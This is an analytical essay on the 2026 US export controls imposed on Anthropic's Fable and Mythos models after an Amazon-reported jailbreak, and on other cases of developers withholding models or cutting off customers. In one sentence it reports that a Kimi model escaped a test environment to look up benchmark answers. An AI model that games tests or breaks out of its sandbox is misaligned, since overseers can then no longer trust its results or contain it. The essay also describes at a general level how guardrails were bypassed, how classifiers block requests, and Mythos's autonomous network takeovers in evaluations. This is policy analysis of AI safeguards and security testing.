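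Anthropic's account is more detailed. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches requests and answers and blocks harmful ones. The classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases, and Fable's users are told when it blocks a request, which then goes to an older model, Opus 4.8. It also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic made four further commitments:

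- designated government partners get earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and can test both before a broad release;
- officials hear quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- Anthropic provides staff and computing power for joint research;
- the company works with the government and its competitors towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

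Anthropic described the commitments as a mix of existing work and new proposals, so it is unclear which of them the government had demanded. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for jailbreak severity. The scale would measure how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker would need to use it, and how easily others could find it. In June the two sides were arguing about whether a flaw was serious without an agreed way to judge severity.

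The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had to wait longer for access. It had only an offer of access on 12 June, though some reports say it was cut off that day. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reports that Anthropic invited the agency into Glasswing after a meeting with the European Commission on 29 May, and that an ENISA official confirmed in early June that it did not yet have active access. Techzine reported that ENISA learned after the order that access was no longer possible. Some existing Glasswing members kept an older version, Mythos Preview.

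After the controls were lifted, Mythos 5 at first remained limited to approved US organisations while Anthropic discussed wider access with the government, so ENISA still could not use it. ENISA received Mythos 5 about three months late and without the newer version 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Long negotiations over the terms of access caused some of that delay. Still, a European official who relied on the published announcements would have thought the restriction ended in June.

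### The government's case

David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar and still an adviser to it, gave the fullest public defence of the order in a post on 13 June. By his account, reported in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had found a way past the guardrails that separated Fable from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. He said Amodei refused the administration's request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and the government then reluctantly imposed the controls. Sacks thought the refusal was inconsistent for a company that claimed to put safety first and had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon.

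Anthropic's own statements give this argument considerable support. The company had said for two months that models of this class were too dangerous for general release, so Fable was only as safe as its safeguards. Officials who hear on a Thursday night that someone has bypassed those safeguards can't be sure by Friday how serious the flaw is. A short pause would cost the company some revenue and annoy its customers, while waiting could help criminals attack a bank or a power grid. Given those stakes, it is reasonable to ask for a pause before studying the finding. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access instead of dismissing the flaw as isolated. A security commentator at Lawfare similarly advised the company to agree when the government asks it to reassess its guardrails.

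Officials also maintain they did not simply take Amazon's word. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reports that when members pressed him on who had done the analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models.

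A second danger may have mattered as much as the jailbreak. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported for the news site Semafor that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Such a group could use the model for attacks or try to copy it by training another model on its answers. This suspicion would explain why Lutnick wrote about foreign military intelligence, and why the order covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass. It is also consistent with the earlier alarm over the Glasswing list and with an incident in April in which outsiders reached Mythos using information from a data breach.

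But the evidence for the Chinese link is thin. Albergotti had one unnamed source and could not establish which group was involved, how it gained access or how the White House knew. Anthropic said officials had not mentioned Chinese access to Mythos in conversations about the jailbreak and the controls. The officials may have been protecting an intelligence source, or the suspicion may have played a smaller part than Albergotti's source believed.

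At least some of Sacks's account is second-hand, since he introduced it as what he believed to be true after conversations with people inside and outside government. Other officials have said anonymously that Anthropic rejected their requests. Their claim is consistent with Anthropic's public statement that Friday, in which the company argued that the finding did not justify a recall.

### Anthropic's case

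Anthropic mainly argued that the jailbreak had uncovered nothing dangerous. In its 12 June statement, Anthropic said the demonstration it had seen turned up a small number of minor vulnerabilities, all already known. The government had supplied only verbal evidence, but Anthropic had read a written report that it believed was the basis for the order. It therefore had some idea of what worried officials, but complained that they had not put their own case in writing.

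Over the next two weeks, Anthropic tried to reproduce the results on other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no ability unique to Mythos. In its view, the safeguards had failed only on requests that were probably harmless but that it had chosen to block as a precaution.

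Anthropic also objected to the standard behind the order. Before the launch, government testers in the United States and Britain, private firms and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Narrower jailbreaks turn up in every model, and Anthropic argued that if one were enough for a recall, no developer could release anything new.

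These tests are fairly persuasive evidence of what Amazon's researchers obtained. They are weaker evidence of what a more determined attacker might have obtained by the same route, which is what an official would have worried about on the night of the report. Anthropic also chose and ran the tests itself. The strongest outside support comes from CAISI, whose researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That account seems to conflict with the testimony of Kessler, who named the same centre when members asked him who assessed the risk. Both could be accurate, because very good safeguards may still be inadequate for a model that does enough damage when they fail.

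Anthropic later produced a classifier within about two weeks, so the government's request was feasible, though hardly within 90 minutes. But a company that needs its product back will fix even a flaw it considers trivial, so the repair does not establish that Anthropic thought the flaw was serious. On 30 June the company still maintained that the blocked behaviour was routine defensive work.

### Retaliation, and Amazon's part

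Critics who saw the order as punishment pointed first to the administration's history with Anthropic. The two had fallen out over military use of the company's models, and Anthropic was fighting its Pentagon blacklisting in court. In October 2025 Sacks had accused the company of using fear to capture its regulators, and before that he had called it "woke". Rozenshtein reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated when the controls arrived, writing that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon right to have permanently thrown Anthropic out of its building.

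Hegseth's remark is good evidence that he was pleased, but weaker evidence that anyone ordered the shutdown to hurt the company. Herrera and Nolan name Bessent and Lutnick as the officials who handled the matter. Kessler testified that is-informed letters, unlike export licences, do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, and that this one had no interagency review. The Pentagon therefore had no formal vote, and fewer people outside the Commerce Department were in a position to object if the reasoning was poor. Sacks denied that the earlier disputes had played any part, though his own quarrels with Anthropic make him an imperfect witness on this point.

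Amazon's motives are also hard to judge. It has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and had a lot to lose from a shutdown just after Anthropic had filed to go public, which makes its warning more believable. But Amazon also develops its own AI models and sells rival developers' models through its cloud service, so it could make up some of the loss if customers moved. The idea that it was sabotaging a competitor is less plausible because it told Anthropic about the jailbreak, and because Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies.

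Reports conflict on whether Amazon volunteered the information. Herrera and Nolan's sources say Jassy mentioned it on a call that was already scheduled. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks. The difference matters because a government that went looking for a flaw in one company's product is easier to suspect of a grudge than one that was told of the flaw unprompted. It would matter less if officials had asked for similar feedback on other companies' models.

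### How others read it at the time

Opinion in Washington was divided. Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who had worked briefly in the administration, wrote that he could not tell whether the order was a legal attack on Anthropic or extreme hawkishness about national security. House members from both parties asked the Commerce Department what standards and evidence it had used, according to Representative Liccardo's office. By August, five Democratic senators accepted in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Senator Gillibrand's office, that the administration may have been responding to real concerns, but they argued that even a justified intervention does harm when nobody can see or predict how officials decide on it.

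In allied capitals, politicians talked more about dependence than about motive. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe said that others can unplug the infrastructure they control. In Britain, the MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable when it was suspended. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reported that Downing Street asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance". Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026) reported that a Commission spokesman accepted that such models raise serious cybersecurity concerns but said that measures against them should not discriminate against partners. Proof of a real danger would not have answered Philippe's point, because it holds whether or not Washington was sincere.

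Security specialists mostly sided with Anthropic on technical grounds. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the Amazon report, which Anthropic had shared with her, and thought the government's response was far out of proportion to it. More than 80 security executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. Kachwala reports in *Cyber leaders urge US to lift curbs on Anthropic's security models* that they argued the ban made it harder to stop attacks. Their agreement is impressive, but they were also losing a tool their profession wanted, and some may have signed without seeing the evidence.

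Customers objected mainly to the interruption. The Next Web (2026) reported that one customer, the American firm Legion LegalTech, sued the government on 23 June and asked a federal judge to cancel the order. The firm had employees in Canada who used Fable. It argued, among other things, that the Commerce Department had exceeded its legal powers, a claim that did not require proof of bad faith.

### Applying the clues

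On 12 June, the government had restricted only one company, which pointed towards pressure, and Anthropic's tests suggested that other models could do everything in the Amazon report. That evidence of pressure became weaker afterwards. An official told Axios that the other models on the market were below Mythos's level, and that any future model at that level would have to go through the government. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model. If the government was concerned about the model's overall capability rather than the particular flaws in the report, Anthropic was the only company with a model to restrict.

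Two weeks later the government asked another developer to limit a release. On 26 June OpenAI limited public access to its new GPT-5.6 after discussions with the administration, according to the letter from Senator Gillibrand's office. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, does not name the developer but reports its announcement that day. The developer said it was releasing its models first to a small group of trusted partners, at the government's request, and called this a "short-term step". OpenAI's chief executive had sat beside Trump at a summit nine days earlier, so the request is some evidence against simple favouritism. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received an order with penalties after its own. Officials may also have approached OpenAI partly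 because people had accused them of singling out Anthropic.

The order's breadth does not fit the stated risks well. An American criminal can use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal can, but the order covered only foreigners. Lutnick relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, but applied the licence requirement to every foreign person. Mayer Brown thinks the fear of foreign military use has a factual basis, given the models' reported capabilities, but calls the order's worldwide reach unprecedented. This breadth suggests that the order was not a carefully designed safety measure, but it is not necessarily evidence of a grudge. Export law is about foreigners, and officials in a hurry may have used the broadest tool they had. A grudge against Anthropic also would not explain why they refused an exemption for Britain.

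Public evidence cannot settle whether the danger was real, because the government has not published its assessment. Describing the jailbreak could have helped attackers before 30 June, but this is a much weaker reason for secrecy now that Anthropic has blocked the technique. A summary of what CAISI found, and when, would now be of little use to an attacker. Kessler's account would be much stronger if CAISI had finished its assessment before the letter went out. If it did most of the work afterwards, the decision would look more like a reaction to phone calls.

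The gains suggest a mixed motive. Anthropic's rivals had 18 days without competition from its best model, but Amazon is the only one that reporting connects to the decision. The government's gain is clearer, since it got earlier access to Anthropic's models and sent other companies a warning. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has tools to limit the spread of their models if they do not follow the path in the June executive order. That is coercion in the sense used here, because it uses control over exports to make companies take part in an officially voluntary scheme, though the purpose may still be safety.

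The suspension also annoyed allies, took a tool away from defenders and alarmed an industry the administration had promised not to burden. But a government bent on punishing Anthropic might have accepted the same drawbacks, so they are weak evidence of the administration's motive.

How the restriction ended is the best evidence for a safety motive. The day after the order, Sacks said the government wanted to lift it once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak, and roughly that happened about two weeks later. Mythos 5, the less guarded version, went back first to vetted organisations, and Fable returned to the public only after the new classifier was ready. Anthropic was still disputing its Pentagon blacklisting, and none of the published terms required it to drop its limits on military use. If the government was using the restriction as leverage in that dispute, it gave up the leverage without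 winning.

The conditions changed over time. One official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own systems, which no repair by Anthropic could have achieved (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*). Others reportedly wanted guardrails that nobody could break. The final terms went beyond the repair to cover future releases. In September Lutnick said of the company, "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side" (Axios, *Lutnick*, 2026). He could have meant the classifier and the testing agreements, or a more general willingness to do as the administration wished. The senators had already asked what legal authority officials rely on when they request changes to a model whose developer faces an export control, and whether they keep a record of those requests. Such a record would show whether anyone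 had asked Anthropic for something unrelated to security.

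## Cases: developers that hold a model back

In June the American government forced a developer to act. Developers also hold models back without a government order, and people then suspect mainly the company, which may want publicity, lack the computers to serve everyone, or favor some customers over others.

### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but refused to publish the full version. The model could continue almost any opening sentence in plausible prose, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It published a much smaller version and said it would watch what happened. Many researchers complained that the company was exaggerating the danger to attract attention, and that academics could not check claims about a model they did not have. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August. By then, two computer scientists had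 built and published their own copy. OpenAI released the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

GPT-2 has since become the standard example of a false alarm. That is a little unfair, because OpenAI had admitted it was unsure about the danger and released the model once its doubts eased. But nobody outside the company had measured the danger before OpenAI withheld the model, so the public had only the company's word for it.

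### Claude Mythos Preview and its outside tests

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first Mythos model, on 7 April 2026. According to Quartz (2026), the company said that only the most skilled human researchers were better than the model at finding and exploiting software flaws. It published a 244-page model card, a document describing a model's abilities and risks. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic had never before published one for a model it was not selling, and that it announced no plans to sell this one.

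This time an outside body, the British government's AI Security Institute, received early access and tested the claim. The law firm Stephenson Harwood points out that the institute had run the same kinds of hacking test on AI models since 2023, so it could compare Mythos with its predecessors. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* called the model a step up, with further improvement at capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text, and significant improvement at simulated attacks with many steps. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, Mythos succeeded in 73% of expert-level exercises, and in 3 of 10 attempts it completed a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network, which no model had done before.

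The simulated network had no monitoring and no security staff defending it, so the institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system. The journalist Tom Quinn therefore thought the question was still open. A month later the institute tested a newer version. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that it took over the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and outperformed OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It also completed a second simulation, which no earlier model had done, in 3 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to show that the model had become twice as reliable, but its success in the second simulation is unlikely to be luck.

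The tests support Anthropic's claim that Mythos was unusually good at hacking, but they do not establish that it was too dangerous to sell. James Lewis of CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that the risk was overstated. He writes that automated tools for finding flaws have existed for years and that at least four other countries have hacking abilities equal or close to those of the United States. By some estimates, Mythos does in hours what other tools do in weeks. Lewis's argument is strongest for states, which already employ skilled hackers. A criminal gang that can't hire such people would gain much more from the model and is less likely to be deterred by fear of retaliation.

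### Who received access

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names the access programme's launch partners, all of them American. They include Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon and Cisco; the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom; the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the programme.

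For about the first eight weeks, almost nobody outside the United States could use the model. TeckNexus' *Anthropic Mythos Model*, a trade-press account, says the British institute was the only foreign body with access. Anthropic reportedly told the European Commission that it would have to ask the US government for permission. The Commission's AI Office had met regularly with Anthropic since August 2025 under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the company had signed. Commission officials also met Anthropic several times about Mythos, where they learned what the company was willing to tell them, but they could not test the model themselves.

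TeckNexus also summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organisations access, citing security concerns. The objection seems plausible, because each additional user adds an account that someone might steal. But by objecting, American officials were also helping to decide which foreign companies could repair their software first.

On 2 June, Anthropic announced an expansion of the programme to about 200 organisations in more than 15 countries, all of which had to meet its security requirements before gaining access (9to5Mac, 2026). The Financial Times reported that they included Samsung and NATO. Most countries still had no organisation in the programme, although their banks and power companies run much of the same software.

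### Why Anthropic withheld it

The safety explanation fits the way the restriction changed. In late May Anthropic said it planned to offer models of this class to all customers soon, but first needed stronger safeguards against hacking. Two weeks later it released Fable 5 with such safeguards and kept the less guarded Mythos 5 for its partners. Ordinary customers got most of what the model could do, while Anthropic still withheld the part it had called dangerous. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a page that logs each release, shows that the company was still limiting access to vetted organisations when it introduced Mythos 5.1.

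The timing fits less well. In April Amodei warned that defenders had six to twelve months to fix the flaws Mythos was finding before Chinese models caught up. Anthropic started selling a public version after two months. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's AI safety paradox*, discusses the release alongside other events from the same half-year, when the company weakened its safety pledge, called for an industry slowdown and filed to go public. Good safeguards could justify an early release, since they are meant to stop attackers from using the model's hacking skills, but a company about to sell shares also had other reasons to hurry.

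A shortage of computing power could also explain a small launch. Serving a large model to millions of people takes many chips, and a company without enough of them might prefer to give danger as its reason. The usage credits do not rule this out, because a programme with a fixed budget and a few dozen members limits demand. However, a shortage does not easily explain why Anthropic kept Mythos 5 restricted after June. Fable 5 runs on the same underlying model and was open to everyone, so the company evidently had the capacity by then. At most, a shortage may have influenced the decision in April.

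Lewis gives the marketing explanation, writing that others before Anthropic have used dire warnings "as a public relations tool", though he allows that the company's leaders may believe what they say. The announcement did bring Anthropic attention. The British tests do not refute this explanation, since a true claim can also be excellent publicity. They do count against a pure stunt, because an independent examiner could have embarrassed Anthropic. Anthropic probably foresaw that it would benefit from the publicity, but no public evidence shows that it would have released the model if nobody had been paying attention.

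Of the possible explanations, favouritism towards American firms matters most to foreign governments. The choice of launch partners may be innocent, because these companies make or maintain software that people use everywhere. When Microsoft or the Linux Foundation repairs a flaw, a hospital in Lyon benefits too. That explanation is less convincing for JPMorganChase, whose own systems are no more important to the world than those of several large European and Asian banks. Anthropic also included Google and Microsoft, which compete with it in AI, so it was not just shutting out rivals. The reported White House objection and the instruction to ask Washington suggest that the government was at least partly responsible for which countries' firms got access, though a European bank without access would have been in the same position whether the government or Anthropic had decided.

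Commercial self-interest is easier to see in a smaller restriction. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) recounts how Fable 5 handled requests that looked like distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's answers. The system passed them to an older model, as it did with hacking requests. It told users about the switch in every category except distillation, the only one in which the immediate threat was to Anthropic's lead over competitors. AI researchers protested, and on 11 June Anthropic apologised and made the distillation safeguards visible too. Distillation can spread dangerous abilities as well as commercial secrets, so there is a safety reason to block it. Hiding the switch is harder to defend, because a paying researcher could have unknowingly published results from the wrong model.

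The Stimson Center accepts that a temporary limit may have been right for Mythos. It objects to making such limits a habit, because they let a few companies and agencies decide who may use powerful AI and draw money away from repairing weak systems. It also cites AI researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by six to nine months, which would make any such limit short-lived. These objections don't depend on Anthropic's motives.

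### OpenAI's limited releases

OpenAI also offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant of its model for security work, only to a limited group. This was less restrictive than Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos, because other customers could still use the ordinary GPT-5.4. OpenAI's restriction also makes it harder to treat Anthropic's decision as one company's eccentricity. Both companies may have limited their hacking tools because they saw a real danger, but OpenAI may instead have acted because it noticed how much attention Anthropic was getting.

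The EU seems to have found OpenAI easier to deal with. According to TeckNexus, the Commission reported progress towards access for trusted European organisations to the next version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, while it still had no access to Mythos. Washington may have worried less about GPT-5.5 because it did worse than the newer Mythos in the British tests. Still, Europeans could reasonably conclude that access depended on the supplier as well as on how dangerous the model was.

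In June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The decision was only partly voluntary, because the earlier order against Anthropic gave OpenAI good reason to think the request was not entirely optional. OpenAI said openly that the government had asked, so outsiders at least knew whom to question, but it did not say what would have happened if it had refused.

### Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro

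The Chinese company Moonshot AI limited a model's hacking ability instead of withholding the model. In October 2026 it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* calls it the company's most capable open-weight model of its size. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the model's hacking ability had grown as a side effect of training it to write code. Moonshot traced the growth to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and the developer rewards success. It removed both before the open release and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

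Moonshot then measured the effect of the cuts with a test that used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had to make the program run code of the model's choosing. A version trained without the cuts succeeded on 90.5% of tasks within three attempts, and the released version on 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had succeeded on 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The cuts therefore took away about a sixth of the improvement since K3 and doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%.

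Maier calls the comparison rare and worth having, but more modest than Moonshot's framing suggests. A model that succeeds four times in five is still good at hacking, and nobody can recall it after release. In its defence, Moonshot says it does not want open weights to push the limits of what AI can do in hacking, and that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. If so, an attacker gains little over a paid account with a closed developer except freedom from that developer's filters and monitoring, but that freedom is a large gain.

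The cuts moved Kimi from ahead of DeepSeek's rival open model to behind it on this test, where Moonshot reported a score of 85.7% for the DeepSeek model. But few customers choose a model for writing exploits, and Moonshot may have hoped to gain in other ways. Constantin notes that the White House had accused the company in July of using banned Nvidia chips, and that K3 had drawn scrutiny in August for escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers. Moonshot therefore had a reason to look responsible whether or not it was worried about hackers.

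Three press reports do not appear to hold a Chinese developer's restraint to a different standard from an American one's, though they are too few to show how observers judge it in general. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) presented the cuts as a response to growing fear of AI-powered hacking. Constantin stressed that nobody outside the company had checked its benchmark figures. Maier made the same complaint, but treated the argument for release as serious and openly made, and suggested asking other developers, open and closed, for the same comparison. More caution about Kimi's figures was reasonable because Kimi, unlike Anthropic's Mythos, had no government examiner when it was announced.

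A fair standard would also treat both companies with the same suspicion. A wary American might say that Moonshot presumably still has the 90.5% version and could share it with the Chinese state. A wary European or Chinese reader could say much the same of Anthropic, which sells the public a guarded model and gives a less guarded one to chosen organisations and American officials. Moonshot's released model is easier for outsiders to check, because once the weights are public, anyone can repeat a hacking test on it without the company's permission. But outsiders cannot test the version without the cuts, so they will have only Moonshot's own estimate of how much capability it gave up.

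### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

On 30 November Amodei published an essay announcing two kinds of restraint, which some news reports treated as one. Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, from November to January. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models it had already trained. Only the pause counts as withholding in the usual sense, because the postponed model does not yet exist.

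The stated reasons also differ. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the passage on pretraining. The delay of at least six weeks was meant to improve the security of the weights and the quality of the model's alignment, meaning how far its behaviour matches what people intend. No incident had prompted it. For the release pause, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the classifiers that catch misuse "were not yet at the standard" more capable models need. Some launches were delayed as a result. Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model during further testing.

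The announcement does not appear to have cost Anthropic much in the stock market. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company went public on 19 November, raising $81 billion in the largest share sale on record, and announced the delay eleven days later. Its shares then rose roughly 7% when the market opened, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). This makes it harder to read the delay as a costly signal, because investors appeared to reward Anthropic for being careful.

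For example, suppose 50% of sincerely worried companies would announce such a delay, but only 10% of publicity-seeking companies would if they expected it to lose them money. A sincere company is then five times as likely as a publicity-seeking one to make the announcement. If publicity-seekers instead expected their shares to rise, perhaps 40% of them would announce a delay. The ratio would then drop to 1.25, and an observer would learn very little about a company's motives from the announcement.

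But the rise is weak evidence about what Anthropic expected. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, cites Reuters for an early price of $98.85, up about 8%, and adds that the shares had dipped below their $83 offer price the week before. Those figures imply a previous close of about $91.50, so the shares had already gained more than 10% from their low before the announcement. Another 7% or 8% was not remarkable for so new a stock. Some investors may also have been buying because of weekend rumours, reported by Nolan but not confirmed by Anthropic, that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

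Even if the delay caused the whole rise, a later reward does not show why Anthropic chose to delay. Investors may have had a sound business reason to value a sincere safety measure, because better safeguards could make another government shutdown less likely. The reward would count against Anthropic only if the company had expected it, and nobody has published evidence that it did.

The second reason for doubt is that the delay may postpone dangerous capabilities by only a few days. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group's model of AI progress estimates that the six-week pretraining delay postpones these capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's other research continues.

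Lifland rates another measure in the essay more highly. Each time Anthropic finishes training a model more capable than any before it, the company will wait 14 days before using that model in research on improving later ones. The forecasters estimate that keeping this up through a period of rapid AI-driven progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They use the AI Futures Project's own model, so their result is not independent support. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the offer absurdly small, comparing it to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving near a cliff in thick fog.

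These estimates measure what the public gains, but the strength of a signal depends on what the sender gives up. In Spence's hiring example, employers learned a great deal from applicants' education even though it made nobody more productive. Six weeks could likewise be a large sacrifice for Anthropic and do almost nothing for safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) maintains that the company has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, and he calls six weeks very substantial when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The forecast weakens that claim somewhat, because if research continues so smoothly that dangerous abilities are delayed by only days, Anthropic's position in the race may not suffer much either.

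Outsiders also cannot see the training schedule Anthropic gave up. A commenter on the LessWrong post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably expose a fake pause. Anthropic has also given outside evaluators, including the testing organisation METR, access similar to an employee's. They might be able to confirm that a training run planned for November did not start, if they are allowed to examine and publish that information.

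The staff transfers are better evidence that Anthropic is giving something up. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that dozens of technical employees had already left the teams that make Anthropic's models more capable to work on alignment, security and safeguards. More than 100 others were following, including several of those teams' senior leaders. Nolan adds that the first group had moved indefinitely. A company that wanted only headlines could have announced a delay without moving anyone. Their absence slows capabilities work every week, and they can't make up the lost time in January, though computers can make up some of it. This evidence is limited because some of the work they moved to also helps sell products, since customers pay for models that follow instructions and don't leak their data.

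Anthropic had more than one audience. It was asking Congress to put limits on the whole industry, which would spare it from slowing down alone. Amodei has said he wants responsible practices to spread to competitors, and in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he acknowledged that people accuse the company of hype and of trying to capture its regulators. Anthropic also faced former allies in the safety movement. Just before the share sale, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and at times is left no choice by circumstances.

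Anthropic has said it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Only Anthropic will judge that progress, so starting on time would prove little. A longer delay would be more persuasive, especially if a competitor had released a better model by then and Anthropic's shares were falling.

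## Cases: developers that cut off customers and countries

Developers have also cut off particular customers, and sometimes whole countries, while continuing to serve everyone else. In one case the developer admitted that its main reason was commercial, so outsiders can compare the security cases with it.

### Windsurf and OpenAI

Windsurf makes a coding tool that lets programmers choose between models from several developers. In early June 2025, Anthropic gave Windsurf less than a week's notice that it was cutting off nearly all of the company's direct access to three Claude models. Windsurf's response now appears as Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), because Cognition, another coding company, later bought Windsurf. Windsurf stopped offering the models to free and trial users unless they supplied their own account key, and it cut the price of using Google's Gemini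 2.5 Pro. It objected that it had always been willing to pay and that Anthropic's conduct would harm many others in the industry.

When Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude, it first said it was prioritising capacity, according to the news digest *Gemini 2.5 Pro June update now available in preview*. Within days its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said the main reason was that OpenAI was reportedly buying Windsurf. At a conference he said it would be odd to supply OpenAI with Anthropic's models, though he also cited limited computing power. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) points out that Windsurf also competed with Anthropic's own coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic did not claim that Windsurf's customers were dangerous.

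The OpenAI purchase fell through, and Cognition bought Windsurf in July. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Windsurf would regain full access to the latest Claude models, and paying users had Claude Sonnet 4 by 16 July. Cognition sells a coding agent called Devin, so Anthropic was evidently willing to supply a competitor to Claude Code. A shortage of computing capacity is unlikely to have ended in six weeks. OpenAI's planned purchase is therefore the best explanation for the cutoff. Outsiders can seldom identify a motive this clearly, because a suspected motive rarely disappears while everything else stays much the same.

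Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude on 29 July (PYMNTS, *Anthropic Yanks OpenAI's Access to Claude Model*). An Anthropic spokesperson said that OpenAI's engineers had been using Claude Code before GPT-5 launched, in "direct violation" of the terms of service. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) quotes the relevant clause, which forbids customers to use Claude to build a competing product, to train a competing model without approval, or to reverse engineer the service. OpenAI replied that it had only been comparing Claude with its own models, which it called standard industry practice. According to The American Bazaar, OpenAI said it respected the decision but was disappointed, since Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API.

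OpenAI's defence does not fully address the clause, because measuring an unreleased model against Claude helps build a competing product even if nobody trains on Claude's answers. But Anthropic said it would keep giving OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety tests, so the companies disagreed about less than the headlines suggested. Fortune (2026) notes that the rivals have at times tested each other's models for safety before release, and a complete cutoff would have removed one of the few outside checks on either company.

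### Blocking countries and owners

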